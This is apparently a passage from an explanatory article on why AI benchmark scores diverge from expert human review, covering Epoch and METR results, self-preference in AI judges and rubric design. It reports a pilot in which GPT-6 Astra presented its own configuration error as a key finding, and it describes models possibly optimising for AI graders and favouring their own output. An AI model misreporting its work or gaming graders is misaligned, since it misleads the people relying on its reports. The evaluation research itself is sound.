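The two newest models are level on the index but 17 points apart when people grade their work. Chance could explain part of the difference, since the October round had only 11 tasks and one attempt at each. Comparisons between the two rounds are even less precise. But the index may also fail to measure a real difference. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and in October the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that requires judgment. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) gives another possible reason, based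 on impression rather than measurement. GPT-6.2 Astra may be very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

None of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. One reason none met the standard is that Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

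A model can meet 82% of the items and still complete none of the tasks because the percentage gives partial credit, while Epoch's standard works like the all-must-pass rule. Hong and colleagues argue that the stricter rule is the right one for deciding whether to automate a job. Someone still has to find and fix every mistake, and the items that a model meets may be the easy ones.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low when testing other models, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A report like this could earn points for good writing and correct formatting, even though a single mistake had made its main conclusion wrong.

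### Could a model do the reviewing?

Developers would like to hand expert review to a model that gives a holistic verdict. METR raised this possibility in 2025, because a model that judges documentation and code quality well could also help train models to write better documentation and code.

In Epoch's results, Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, so a model reviewing its own reports might have approved work that Epoch's staff would have sent back. More capable models may not solve this problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability doesn't reduce self-preference and can make it worse.

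A reviewer from another model family should do better. Pombal and colleagues found the bias even when judges only had to predict whether a program would pass a test, so narrow questions alone aren't enough. Running the test avoids the bias completely, which is a good reason to use tests wherever they apply.

### Which missing qualities could become questions?

Some of the problems in METR's table would be easy to check automatically. A benchmark could run existing programs that find formatting and type errors. A program can also check the tests that an agent writes. As with SWE-bench's fix tests, a useful test for a bug should fail on the old code and pass on the new code. A program can check that documentation exists, and a judge could answer whether it explains every input. It is harder to test whether the explanation is clear.

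Only part of code quality can be broken into narrow questions. "Does the change repeat code that the project already has?" is a good one. But a maintainer also has to judge whether a change will make later work harder, which depends on the rest of the project and its developers' plans. As with the relevance of a summary, a broad yes/no question such as "Is the code easy to maintain?" only restates the problem.

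In research, the right question is often obvious only afterwards. Anyone who has read about the pilot experiment can write "Did the length limit cut off any answers?", and a program could check it. Before the experiment, that was one of countless things that might go wrong. Epoch's November round showed that the models were weak at picking out the most important finding, and this is similarly hard to write a question about in advance. Staff who have already done the same analysis can put the finding in the rubric, but when the research is new, the person writing the rubric doesn't know what the finding will be.

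METR considers whether some of the experts' standards, such as documentation and readable code, might matter less if AI agents maintain the software, since agents can remember more and work faster than people. It thinks this is somewhat unlikely because these qualities help any large project grow. But if it happened, some changes that maintainers reject today would be good enough, and the gap between passing the tests and passing review would overstate the models' shortcomings.
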